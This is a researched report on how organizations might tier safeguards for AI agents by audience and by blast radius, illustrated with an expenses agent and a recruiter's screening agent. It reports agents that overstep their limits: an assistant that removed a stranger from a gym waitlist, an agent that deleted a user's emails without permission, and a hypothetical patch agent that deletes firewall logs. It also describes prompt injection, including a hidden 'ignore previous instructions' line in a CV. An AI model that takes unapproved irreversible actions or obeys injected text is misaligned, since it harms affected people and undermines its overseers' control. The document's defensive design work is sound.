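# Tiering AI agent safeguards by audience and blast radius within one organization

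## What an AI agent can do in an organization, and what can restrain it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools, such as reading files, sending messages or changing records. One organization may run many agents, from an assistant that an employee built for private use to a system that answers customers. Using the same safeguards for both would either make the private assistant too restricted to be useful or leave customers exposed. Some organizations therefore sort their agents into tiers, each with a fixed set of controls. They may sort by audience, meaning the people who use an agent, or by blast radius, meaning everything a failing or hijacked agent could damage or expose before someone stops it. The two measures often give different rankings, since an agent with a single user can still have access to a whole company's files.

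### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers in text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, people set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent then acts over time towards a result, even a loosely defined one. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on smaller companies, also distinguishes agents from robotic process automation, which repeats fixed steps in stable software, and from copilots, which assist a person inside a task. To check an invoice, a chatbot can compare documents that someone pastes in, whereas an agent can find the invoice, look up the purchase order and the delivery receipt, compare all three and prepare a report on any mismatch.

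An AI agent works in a loop. Its software gives a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, a goal and a list of tools. The model requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model makes its next request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may fetch data and tools for the model several times before it returns a response. Because ordinary software carries out the model's requests, an organization can add a check before each one runs.

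Employees can now build agents without a programmer. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a product in which an employee (the agent's maker) explains a job in plain words, and ChatGPT helps to define the steps, connect the tools and test the result. OpenAI's accounting team made an agent that prepares parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations, and produces working papers for reviewers. These agents can run on a schedule without anyone watching.

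### Tools, data and identity

A tool is a function in another program that the agent can call. Read-only tools return information without changing the source. Write tools change something, and it matters a great deal whether anyone can undo the change. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. That customer was one of the affected people, meaning anyone an agent's actions affect, whether or not they use the agent.

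An agent's data can come from more places than its maker has in mind. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists instructions, attached files, memory, connected apps and, for agents in Slack, the contents of the channel. What the agent can read depends on permissions in the source systems, the connections administrators have switched on, and how the agent signs in.

An agent signs in with credentials, such as a password or digital key, which tie each request to an account with certain permissions. With user credentials, the agent has the permissions of the person using it, while with maker credentials it always has its maker's permissions. The two give the same access while the maker is the only user, but once she shares the agent, maker credentials can let other people see and do things that only she should.

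Even in Microsoft's own products, it isn't safe to assume that an agent acts with the permissions of the person using it, although Microsoft's *Building trustworthy AI* states that agents "generally operate as the calling user". By default, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, lets makers choose between the user's credentials and their own, but an administrator can narrow the choice. Microsoft sensibly recommends maker credentials for low-risk lookups, such as a weather forecast, and user credentials when an agent retrieves data that only the user may see. If an administrator forbids maker credentials altogether, agents that run in the background fail because nobody is present to sign in.

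An agent can also have its own account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with its own keys. One reason is accountability, because if an agent uses an employee's account, the records may not show whether the agent or the employee acted. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organizations could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity.

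Whatever the account, the usual rule is least privilege, which means granting only the access that the task requires. The agencies illustrate the risk of ignoring this rule with an imaginary agent that installs security patches and has broad write access across the file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs. Programmers can work out which permissions a conventional program needs because they wrote its steps, but an agent's steps may emerge only as it works. Booth and colleagues list this problem as an open question on which they want outside advice.

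### Prompt injection

Excess permissions are more dangerous because outsiders can sometimes steer an agent. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the attack works, the system treats the line as an instruction.

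Programmers can eliminate SQL injection, an older attack, by making a database keep commands apart from the data it stores. A language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between its owner's instructions and a stranger's words. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection.

In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Attackers can easily reach an agent that reads a mailbox, since anyone who knows the address can send it text.

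How often the attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the full conversation, which an outsider sending an email would seldom be able to do.

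Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers in a test by the security company Gray Swan had a 2.0% success rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 test scenarios for agents that operate a web browser. An agent that reads strangers' emails all year still faces some risk, because senders can keep trying with almost no effort.

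David C's post advises designers to plan for attacks that succeed. They should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, then limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgment. The post also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under that rule, a model reading email from strangers would have no access to privileged tools.

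### The controls an organization can vary

Microsoft compares controls on agents to expense approval. People often approve the wrong claims, and companies tolerate this because they also run audits and limit how much one mistake can cost. Agents likewise need controls that act both before and after harm occurs.

| Control | What it involves | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Someone other than the maker examines the agent before more people can use it | Prevents harm |
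| Limits on sharing | A setting caps who can use the agent | Prevents harm |
| Limits on tools and data | Administrators or makers remove tools, narrow them, or close off data | Prevents harm |
| Human approval of actions | A person confirms an action before it takes effect | Prevents harm |
| Logging and monitoring | Software records what the agent does and flags unusual activity | Detects harm |
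| Shutdown | An administrator suspends the agent or withdraws its credentials | Stops further harm |
| Rollback | Someone restores earlier records or an earlier version of the agent | Undoes harm, where possible |

The preventive controls have gaps that are not obvious from their names. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a help page for makers and administrators, says that a maker can restrict an agent to sending email within one domain or reading one particular document. Such restrictions apply to the agent's requests to an app, not to the data the app returns. A maker can stop an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search may still return a message that contains it.

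Human approval varies in strictness too. OpenAI's agents ask for approval before every write action by default, but an agent's maker can turn this off for some apps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that they classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Koch and Wellbrock describe agent designs that a company could adopt in sequence as trust grows. A "read-first" agent searches and drafts but cannot write to other systems. A "prepare-and-approve" agent sets up an email or a booking for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent completes narrowly defined routine cases alone and passes every deviation to a person. In all of these designs, approval is a weaker safeguard when the person giving it pays less attention.

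How well a control works after an agent has acted depends on its speed and on what can still be reversed. OpenAI logs each run of an agent and each call to a connected app, and aims to have 99% of events in the log within 30 minutes. That is fast enough for an investigation but far too slow to stop an email from being sent. Suspending an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Makers can also repair an agent by republishing an earlier version, but this doesn't restore any records the agent has altered. Logs also need protection, as the firewall example suggests, and the agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs.

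### What a tier decides

Few organizations could apply all of these controls at full strength to every agent. Microsoft points out that an agent can take minutes to build while a manual review can take weeks, and that employees with no approved route tend to build things out of sight. Organizations can use tiers to match an agent's controls to what it could do and whom it could affect. They set each tier's controls in advance, so nobody has to negotiate them for each agent.

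Microsoft, which calls its tiers zones, suggests that governance should establish what data an agent can access, how widely people can share the agent, what actions it can take, what identity it runs under and how much oversight applies as risk rises. Sharing concerns the agent's audience, while data, actions and identity mostly affect its blast radius. A company that answers all these questions may still not know which answer should count most when they point to different tiers. Published schemes number their tiers in opposite directions, so "lowest", "middle" and "highest" are safer than numbers.

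The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Following that stricter advice would make much of this sorting unnecessary. Koch and Wellbrock are more permissive, but they too rule out autonomous high-value payments as a starting point. Organizations already use agents for more than the agencies recommend, as OpenAI's accounting agent shows. An organization that lets agents work on its accounts has to decide how to treat them differently from agents that summarize meetings.

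### The expenses agent

In a hypothetical case, a finance employee builds an expenses agent for herself. It has two read-only tools, one for her mailbox and one for a shared finance folder. It also has a reversible write tool that creates draft accounting entries and an irreversible tool that makes payments. She approves every action. Nine colleagues later start using the agent, followed by suppliers.

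## Sorting agents by whom they serve

When nine colleagues start using the expenses agent, a scheme that sorts agents by audience may move it to a higher tier even though its tools have not changed. Ten people now depend on it, and nine of them did not build it. Audience is an attractive measure partly because it is easy to apply. The software already records who has access to an agent, and a maker who knows nothing about security can still say whether she built it for herself, her team or the public. Microsoft relies heavily on audience in its advice to customers, but it also considers other factors, and its publications are inconsistent about which tier a team's agents belong in.

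### Microsoft's three zones

Each of Microsoft's zones has particular building tools and, for agents made in Copilot Studio, particular environments. An environment is a container in Microsoft's Power Platform software that determines where an agent's data is stored, who can build there and which outside services the agents can reach. Administrators can therefore enforce much of a zone's policy through settings instead of relying on makers to read a document. The table combines the definitions in Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy*, part of its Copilot Studio guidance, with details from *Agent Lifecycle Management and Governance*, which Bhusal and Meer (2026) presented to administrators.

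| | Zone 1 (lowest) | Zone 2 (middle) | Zone 3 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build | Anyone | Makers with training and IT approval | Professional developers |
| Main tools | SharePoint; Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Studio | Microsoft Foundry; Copilot Studio |
| Intended users | The maker, and on some pages the team | Teams and departments | The whole organization |
| Review | Fixed limits in place of review | Review process run by IT, with a coach | The organization's standard software process and its strongest security controls |
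| Monitoring | Administrators review usage | Administrators track usage and security posture | Administrators track usage and security posture |

Under Zone 1's fixed limits, agents are read-only and draw only on content that the maker can already open. According to Bhusal and Meer, they also run only with user credentials and use only connectors (ready-made links to other services) for Microsoft 365 and Power Platform. The software can automatically send each new maker to a personal environment with sharing turned off. Above Zone 1, administrators approve the environments, restrict who can do what inside them, and use a release pipeline that tracks versions.

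These limits exist only if an administrator has set them up. In their webinar *Building an AI-ready organization*, Nyazema, Bhaviri Setty and Auguillard of Microsoft's Power Platform staff warn that without such safeguards every environment behaves like the middle zone. A company could therefore announce tight limits for its lowest tier but have few in place.

These definitions don't mention customers. Microsoft describes Zone 3 as the place for agents that serve the whole organization, so a company has to infer that public agents belong there too. An administrator also can't tell whom an agent serves just from knowing it was built in Copilot Studio, because Microsoft's advice to the public sector recommends that tool both for departmental agents and for agents that serve citizens.

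### Where team agents belong

Suppose eight people in a marketing team want to share an agent that answers questions about their campaign plans. Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent about which tier it belongs in. The text of the Copilot Studio guidance puts "personal and team productivity agents" in Zone 1, so any of the eight could build it unaided, but a table on the same page puts team and department agents in Zone 2, where the maker needs training and a coach. Microsoft's blog post *Evolving Power Platform Governance for AI Agents* matches the table, with personal productivity in the lowest zone and team-based work in the middle one. Bhusal and Meer go further and disable sharing in Zone 1. Microsoft's *Building trustworthy AI*, however, uses one risk profile for agents that serve oneself or immediate teammates, and a separate one for agents shared more broadly.

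The discrepancy matters because it affects whether the marketing team needs IT's help. It probably arises partly because the writers had different tools in mind. Bhusal and Meer note that only people with access to a SharePoint site can use its agents, and that the answers depend on the permissions of whoever is asking. Eight teammates who can all open the campaign plans would learn nothing from such an agent that they couldn't have looked up. A Copilot Studio agent may also take actions, and a teammate can trigger one without understanding it. An organization that adopts zones should pick one boundary and write it down. Team agents that only read content the whole team can open seem reasonable candidates for the lowest tier.

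Nyazema and colleagues propose a more coherent boundary, which depends on audience and tools together. They divide the lowest zone into two kinds of environment. In the default environment, which everyone in the company shares, a maker can offer an agent to all her colleagues if it draws on Microsoft 365 data and takes no external actions. In a personal environment, she can use any connector and build agents that operate independently, but nobody else can use her agents. A maker who wants both a large audience and powerful tools has to leave the lowest zone.

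The personal environment is the weak point of this proposal, because an agent with one user can still pay the wrong supplier. The presenters would allow all connectors there, so the expenses agent could have qualified with its payment tool included while it had only one user.

"Audience" has a second meaning in some of this material. Microsoft's *Administering and Governing Agents*, a white paper for IT staff, uses "user audiences" to mean the people who create agents: ordinary employees, more technical makers, and developers. It recommends more governance as these groups build more complex agents. A builder's skill may make an agent less likely to fail, but it has little to do with how many people a failure would reach. A company that borrows from several Microsoft documents therefore needs to check whether "audience" in each one means the people who build agents or the people the agents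 serve.

### How Microsoft governs its own employees' agents

Microsoft Digital, the company's IT organization, has a practical reason not to review everything. The company has about 200,000 employees and more than 500,000 enabled Microsoft 365 apps and agents (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026, *How Microsoft Does IT*). Microsoft's guide to its internal practice, *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, sets out a matrix in which the rules for an agent depend on its reach, the tool used to build it and the sources it draws on.

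| Building tool | What the agent can do | How far it can spread | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint | Answer questions from SharePoint content | By link or in Teams chat | None |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answer questions from SharePoint, websites and preapproved internal sources | By link | None |
| Copilot Studio, retrieval and task agents | Take read-only actions | By link, to up to 10 people from a personal environment | None listed at this scale |
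| Copilot Studio, custom agents | Read or write through connectors | To 10 people, or through the company catalog | For the catalog: security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI and a check specific to the environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Call other programs directly | As a Teams app or through the catalog | The same reviews before publication |

The review an agent needs depends on what it can do as well as how many people it reaches. Microsoft lists no numerical cap for agents that only answer questions from existing content. One of them could spread by link through a large department without any review, and IT would step in only if someone asked for its removal. A custom agent that writes to other systems can have ten users before its maker must put it through the catalog's reviews. Microsoft says that agents that write data, take actions or create items need more review than those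 that only read and present. But the matrix ties its named reviews to publication, so a small group may be able to use an agent with write access before any of those reviews happen.

The expenses agent is right at this boundary because it has exactly ten users, the finance employee and nine colleagues. If the company followed Microsoft's matrix literally, adding an eleventh user would trigger a review, even though the agent's ability to make payments had not.

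Microsoft's justification for leaving simple agents alone is also less reassuring than it sounds. Microsoft says in the guide that existing data controls can prevent overexposure because these agents' access is "tied to their creators' identities and access". But if an agent really did read files with its creator's permissions, a shared link might show colleagues documents that they couldn't open themselves. The white paper offers a better reason for SharePoint agents, which by default can reach only what the current user can reach. Adding a user to those agents therefore adds little exposure, while each new user of an agent that runs on maker credentials could add more.

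Microsoft Digital also sorts the agents its staff want to publish by risk. Powers and colleagues describe an assessment with six headings: data, compliance, security, identity, responsible AI and actions. Depending on the result, an agent gets automatic approval, goes live while reviewers assess it, waits for approval, or needs a high-risk exception. The number of users is not one of the headings, but assessors do consider external use and how far an agent's permissions reach.

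Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent shows why the number of employees an agent serves would be a poor substitute for these questions. The agent helps staff with IT problems, facilities requests and human resources questions. European works councils, which represent employees, carried out an additional review before Microsoft could use it in their workplaces. Microsoft says this was because the agent might have access to sensitive personal information. An agent that gave the same employees directions to meeting rooms would presumably not have needed the review.

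### Schemes outside Microsoft

Stanford University's *Governance Framework* gives every AI system a risk tier based on how severe the consequences of a failure could be, and a separate deployment category based on where the system acts and who is exposed to it. It also labels each system as approved or third-party. Together these determine whether staff can deploy the system themselves with a checklist or must also go through a data risk assessment, which high-risk systems always need. The advantage over a single scale of zones is that a system with only one user can still get a high risk tier if the consequences could be severe.

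The University of St. Thomas, another American university, pays more attention to autonomy. The top tier in its *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* covers systems that coordinate work across several university systems with little or no human intervention and can make operational decisions. These systems need executive review, though a single administrator could be the only user.

*Copilot Studio Governance for Public Sector* (Wallace and McLendon, 2026), written by Microsoft staff, proposes that every agent begin with a form in which its maker declares its purpose and the sensitivity of its data as well as its intended audience. Low-risk agents need only the maker's approval, while IT or security staff must approve agents that act on behalf of users or reach restricted data. The form takes the maker a few minutes. For agents with few users, the question about purpose is the most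 important.

### Users and affected people

An agent's users give it tasks or read its answers, but it can also affect people who do neither. When an agent summarizes its maker's own notes, the maker is both the only user and the only person affected. With a company's holiday-booking agent, most of the people who could suffer from a mistake also use the agent to make bookings. In other cases, the users and the people affected are almost entirely different people. The Australian gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list had never used the assistant that removed it.

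Two hypothetical agents show how much the groups can differ. A retailer puts an FAQ agent on its website to answer questions about opening hours, delivery and returns. It draws only on pages the retailer has already published, cannot change any records, and has thousands of users. A recruiter builds a screening agent for her own use. It reads a folder of CVs and ranks the three hundred applicants for a job, and she then reads the top thirty. This agent has one user but affects three hundred people, most of whom will never learn that it exists.

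Sorting by audience puts the FAQ agent in the highest tier and the recruiter's agent in the lowest. That may be a mistake, depending on why a larger audience should mean more risk.

### Why a larger audience can mean more risk

The FAQ agent has many users, and if it misstates the returns deadline, it may mislead everyone who asks before the retailer notices. Counting users works reasonably well here because the people misled are the users themselves, although each loses little and can check the published page. The recruiter's agent has only one user, but if it marks down applicants who took a career break, it does so for every such applicant in the pile. The number of people affected matters in both cases, and audience is useful only as an estimate of it.

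Users who didn't build an agent also tend to know less about its limits. The retailer's staff know that the FAQ agent covers only a few published pages, but a visitor may ask it whether a product is safe for someone with an allergy. Wallace and McLendon recommend three measures that make sense for the FAQ agent: telling users they are dealing with AI, adding disclaimers on sensitive subjects, and giving users a way to report problems.

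The recruiter knows her agent's limits far better than a website visitor would, but that knowledge does little to protect applicants. She will probably notice a weak candidate in the top thirty, but not a strong one ranked 210th, because she never opens that CV. Over several rounds of hiring, she may come to trust the agent more than it deserves, since she sees only one of the two kinds of mistake.

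A public agent also takes input from strangers, any of whom can try to manipulate it. An attacker who takes over the FAQ agent gains access only to information that was already public, though he might get it to produce something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. The recruiter's agent also takes input from strangers, through their CVs, and any applicant could try the hidden line from David C's example. If it succeeds, another applicant may lose a place in the top thirty. An organization should measure exposure to prompt injection by counting the people whose text reaches the agent, a number that access settings don't show.

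Finally, an organization has legal duties to its customers that it may not have to its own staff. Wallace and McLendon point out that an agent's channel, such as Teams or a public website, determines who can reach it and which compliance duties apply. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU duty to tell people they are interacting with AI took effect on 2 August 2026. An organization can also be liable for a wrong public answer that involves no private data. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares.

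The FAQ agent's large audience justifies accuracy testing, disclosure and a channel for complaints. It is a much weaker reason for controls that protect private data or prevent harmful transactions, because the agent has no private data and can't make transactions. A company that gave every public agent its most demanding security review would spend much of that effort on agents with little to steal. Audience seems more useful for deciding which controls an agent needs than for ranking agents from safe to dangerous.

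### The recruiter's agent under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by what people use them for. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, describes four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The high-risk level includes tools for employment and managing workers, such as software that sorts CVs for recruitment. One of the Commission's reasons for regulating AI is that people often can't find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring process has unfairly disadvantaged someone. An applicant faces the same problem whether one recruiter uses the software or a thousand do.

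Article 6(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that renames CV files and puts them in folders might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so an agent that evaluates and ranks applicants would have great difficulty qualifying.

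The high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, as the law firm Lewis Silkin records in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

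Mills reports that the postponement did not change the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight. A screening agent that first goes into service after 2 December 2027 will fall under them even if it only ever has one user. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified the grace period in Article 111(2). This exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

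A company could also take on more responsibility than it expects. The Act places heavier obligations on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, than on deployers, which use them. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) states that a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use assumes provider-level obligations. The recruiter may think of the agent she made from a general-purpose tool as a personal shortcut, but her employer could take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system that nobody in its legal department knew about.

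The internal schemes differ in whether they would flag or restrict this agent. It only reads files and presents a ranking, so the recruiter could build it in SharePoint without a review under Microsoft's matrix. It also meets the Zone 1 limits because it stays private, writes nothing and reads only CVs she is entitled to open. Restricting write access doesn't help, because the recruiter sends the rejections herself. Powers and colleagues include sensitive uses in their risk assessment, but they describe that assessment as part of publishing, and she has no reason to publish the agent.

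Stanford's separate tier for the severity of consequences would make the problem more likely to be noticed, provided that someone submitted the agent for classification. The form that Wallace and McLendon propose would also make this more likely, because the recruiter would have to state the agent's purpose before building it. An organization can leave its lowest tier mostly unrestricted and still require builders to answer one question: will the agent's output influence a decision about someone who doesn't use it? The finance employee would have had to answer yes even when she was the expenses agent's only user, because it was already preparing payments to suppliers.

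## Blast radius: how far a failure can reach

An agent's blast radius is all the money, records, running services and confidential data it can reach when it fails. Software engineers used the term long before AI agents, for the part of a system that one fault can take down. Blast radius measures potential damage more directly than audience does. The expenses agent could pay suppliers even when it had only one user, so its audience was a poor guide to the damage it could do.

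To estimate the expenses agent's blast radius, the company would first check which account the payment tool draws from and how much the agent could send. It would then check what the mailbox and the finance folder contain. It should also look for access that nobody meant to give the agent, such as a password in an old email.

### How it differs from other measures of risk

Blast radius is how far an agent's failure can reach, which is separate from how likely the agent is to fail. If the finance employee switches the expenses agent to a more reliable model, the agent will make fewer mistakes but will still have access to the same money.

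Autonomy is how much an agent does between human checks. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an agent from OpenClaw, an open-source platform, deleted a Meta employee's emails without permission after she asked it to sort her inbox. The agent had more autonomy than she wanted, but the reported damage was confined to one inbox. An agent that asks before every step has less autonomy, but its blast radius can be much larger if one of those steps is a bank transfer and the person approving it isn't paying attention.

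Reversibility is separate from blast radius. The Australian gym assistant removed one customer from a waiting list and couldn't put the customer back, so the damage was tiny but permanent. An agent that misfiles 50,000 documents has a large blast radius even if an administrator can restore them by the next morning.

These properties affect one another. If an agent sends a wrong email every minute, someone who notices and stops it after five minutes limits the damage to five emails. Monitoring helps much less when an agent can delete a database in seconds.

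### Three meanings in recent papers

Papers from 2026 use "blast radius" for quite different quantities. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses it as one of twelve scores for classifying agents. The lowest score is for a "single user or small scope", the middle one for a team or department, and the highest for an enterprise-wide or public-facing agent. The framework has separate scores for system reach, autonomy and reversibility.

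Although Liu and colleagues describe the score as the scale of potential harm, its levels mostly describe the agent's audience. An assessor who followed them literally would give the expenses agent the lowest score while it had one user, even with its payment tool. The paper's examples don't follow the levels consistently. Knowledge assistants, which include customer-facing FAQ agents, get the lowest score even though "public-facing" is part of the highest level. Agents that make purchases and payments also get the lowest score, and are rated fully reversible. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that different assessors may reach different results. A company using the scheme would do well to write down whether its scores measure the number of users or the potential harm.

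Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, define blast radius as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They propose a register that classifies agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius, but not by number of users. They also count access that an agent holds but doesn't normally use, because an attacker may activate it. By this definition, the expenses agent's blast radius includes every dollar its payment tool could send, even if its maker has only used the agent for small reimbursements.

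*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) uses a third definition, in which the blast radius of a failure is all the agents that use the failed agent's output, directly or through another agent. Sriram Nagaraj co-wrote both papers, so the term varies even within one researcher's work. This definition helps an organization decide which agents to suspend after a failure. It would be a poor guide to the expenses agent, whose blast radius would be zero if no other agent used its output, however much money it could send.

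Nagaraj and Lee's meaning of "blast radius" is the closest to the one used here. It is also the most useful for setting controls, because an administrator can determine much of the blast radius from permissions and account limits.

### Severity and the chance of recovery

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost times the amount owed. For agents it becomes:

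expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The severity term is:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Here ψ (psi) is the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. Suppose a company notices 80% of wrong accounting entries in time and can correct 95% of those. Then ψ is 0.76, and severity is 24% of the original magnitude. For a payment that nobody can recall, ψ is zero and the whole loss remains. Magnitude should mean the harm per record or payment, since blast radius already counts how many are affected.

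Autonomy affects the probability of at least one harmful action, which is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the risk at each step and T is the number of steps before review. With the paper's illustrative risk of 0.4% per step, an agent that takes 12 steps has a 4.7% chance of at least one harmful action. Doubling the steps to 24 raises that to 9.2%. Nagaraj and Lee describe the increase as faster than proportional, but under their formula it is slightly less than proportional.

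A company that estimates the three factors separately and multiplies their averages will probably underestimate the expected loss, because one successful attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from monitoring and extend the agent's access at the same time. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-operations agent, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the actual average was $1,775. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the reason for the gap applies to any agent that outsiders can attack.

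### When review and rollback are not enough

Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 1.6 deals with harm that is both irreversible and too large for the company to accept. Their model has three kinds of control: review, which catches harmful actions; rollback, which they group with limits on blast radius; and prevention, which makes an action impossible. The theorem gives a condition under which no amount of review and rollback will do. It rests on four assumptions:

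- A1: Each kind of harm is a sum of individual losses, and controls shrink each loss by a definite proportion.
- A2: More review and rollback shrink recoverable losses exponentially.
- A3: Review and rollback have no effect on irreversible catastrophes, each of which costs at least an amount θ (theta). Only prevention reduces them.
- A4: The company measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and uses the most damaging of a finite list of attack scenarios.

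Let p be the highest probability of a catastrophe in any scenario. Let τ (tau) mark off the worst cases, so that 0.99 means the worst 1%. Without prevention, expected shortfall can't fall below:

θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

If that figure exceeds the company's limit, the company needs prevention.

In the proof, a company spends without limit on review and rollback, which shrinks its recoverable losses towards zero but leaves catastrophes unchanged. In the paper's example, a catastrophe happens in about 0.59% of sessions and costs at least $50,000. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in that group is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500, which is far above the company's limit of $2,500.

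The derivation is sound. The minimum would hold even if review and rollback had no effect on recoverable losses, contrary to what the proof assumes, because total losses would only be higher. But A3 already assumes most of the conclusion, since if review can't affect a catastrophe, more review won't help. In practice, the theorem gives designers a test they can run before building anything.

A3 is also doubtful for many real agents, because a person who approves payments before they go out will stop some of the bad ones. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and note that if review blocks a catastrophe with probability q, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − q. On their numbers, the minimum falls below the $2,500 limit once reviewers block about 92% of catastrophic actions. However, the expected shortfall in their simulation was $147,979, well above the minimum, and reviewers would have to block more than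 98% of catastrophic actions to bring it under the limit.

The finance employee might manage that with ten payments a month, but probably not with hundreds a day. In an earlier simulation in the same paper, reviewers who could stop irreversible actions blocked 90% of the harmful ones they examined, but they didn't have time to examine everything. About one session in 1,500 still ended in a catastrophe. At that rate, an agent that handles a million sessions a year would cause roughly 660 catastrophes a year, while a personal agent that runs 500 times a year would cause one about every three years.

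Limits on blast radius can also break A3. If the bank refuses any payment above $500, the agent can't make a $50,000 mistake in one transfer, and a daily limit stops it from making a hundred smaller ones. These limits reduce the loss without taking away the agent's ability to pay, even if one preserves the theorem by calling them prevention.

The result also depends on how the company measures risk and how likely catastrophes are. If the company looked only at the loss that 99% of sessions stay below, it could miss a catastrophe that occurs in 0.59% of sessions. If catastrophes happened in fewer than one session in 2,000, the theorem's minimum would no longer exceed the limit. Nagaraj and Lee regard estimating such probabilities as the central unsolved problem, because the events are rare and attackers change their methods.

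Their design rule is easier to apply than the theorem. When harm would be irreversible and above the company's limit, either the agent must lack the permission or the action must take a separate path, outside the agent, with its own authorization. If a finance employee clicked "approve" in the expenses agent's own window, that would count as review, not as a separate path. For a separate path, the agent could prepare the payment and a colleague could release it in the bank's system, using a login the agent can't use. That seems worth doing even without an estimate of p, since it would take a small finance team only a few minutes per payment.

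### Audience against blast radius

An agent can combine either size of audience with either size of blast radius.

| | Small blast radius | Large blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Small audience | An agent that summarizes its maker's own notes | An engineer's coding agent that can reach a key to the company's live database |
| Large audience | A retailer's FAQ agent that reads only published pages | A customer service agent that can refund any order and edit any account |

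Sorting by audience works for the notes agent and the customer service agent, but it overestimates the risk of the FAQ agent and underestimates the risk of the coding agent. The second mistake is worse because the engineer's company may lose its database, while the retailer only wastes some reviewers' time on a harmless website tool.

Even with only one user, the expenses agent belongs with the coding agent because it can send money that nobody can recover. Prompt injection is already a danger because the agent reads a mailbox. Having the employee approve each action makes a bad payment less likely, but it doesn't reduce the amount the agent could send.

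When nine colleagues join, the payment tool can reach the same money, but more users create more opportunities for error. The effect on confidential data depends on the agent's credentials. If it runs on maker credentials, colleagues could ask it about messages in the finance employee's mailbox. If it runs on user credentials, it reads each user's own mail, which protects the finance employee's messages but gives attackers ten mailboxes to target.

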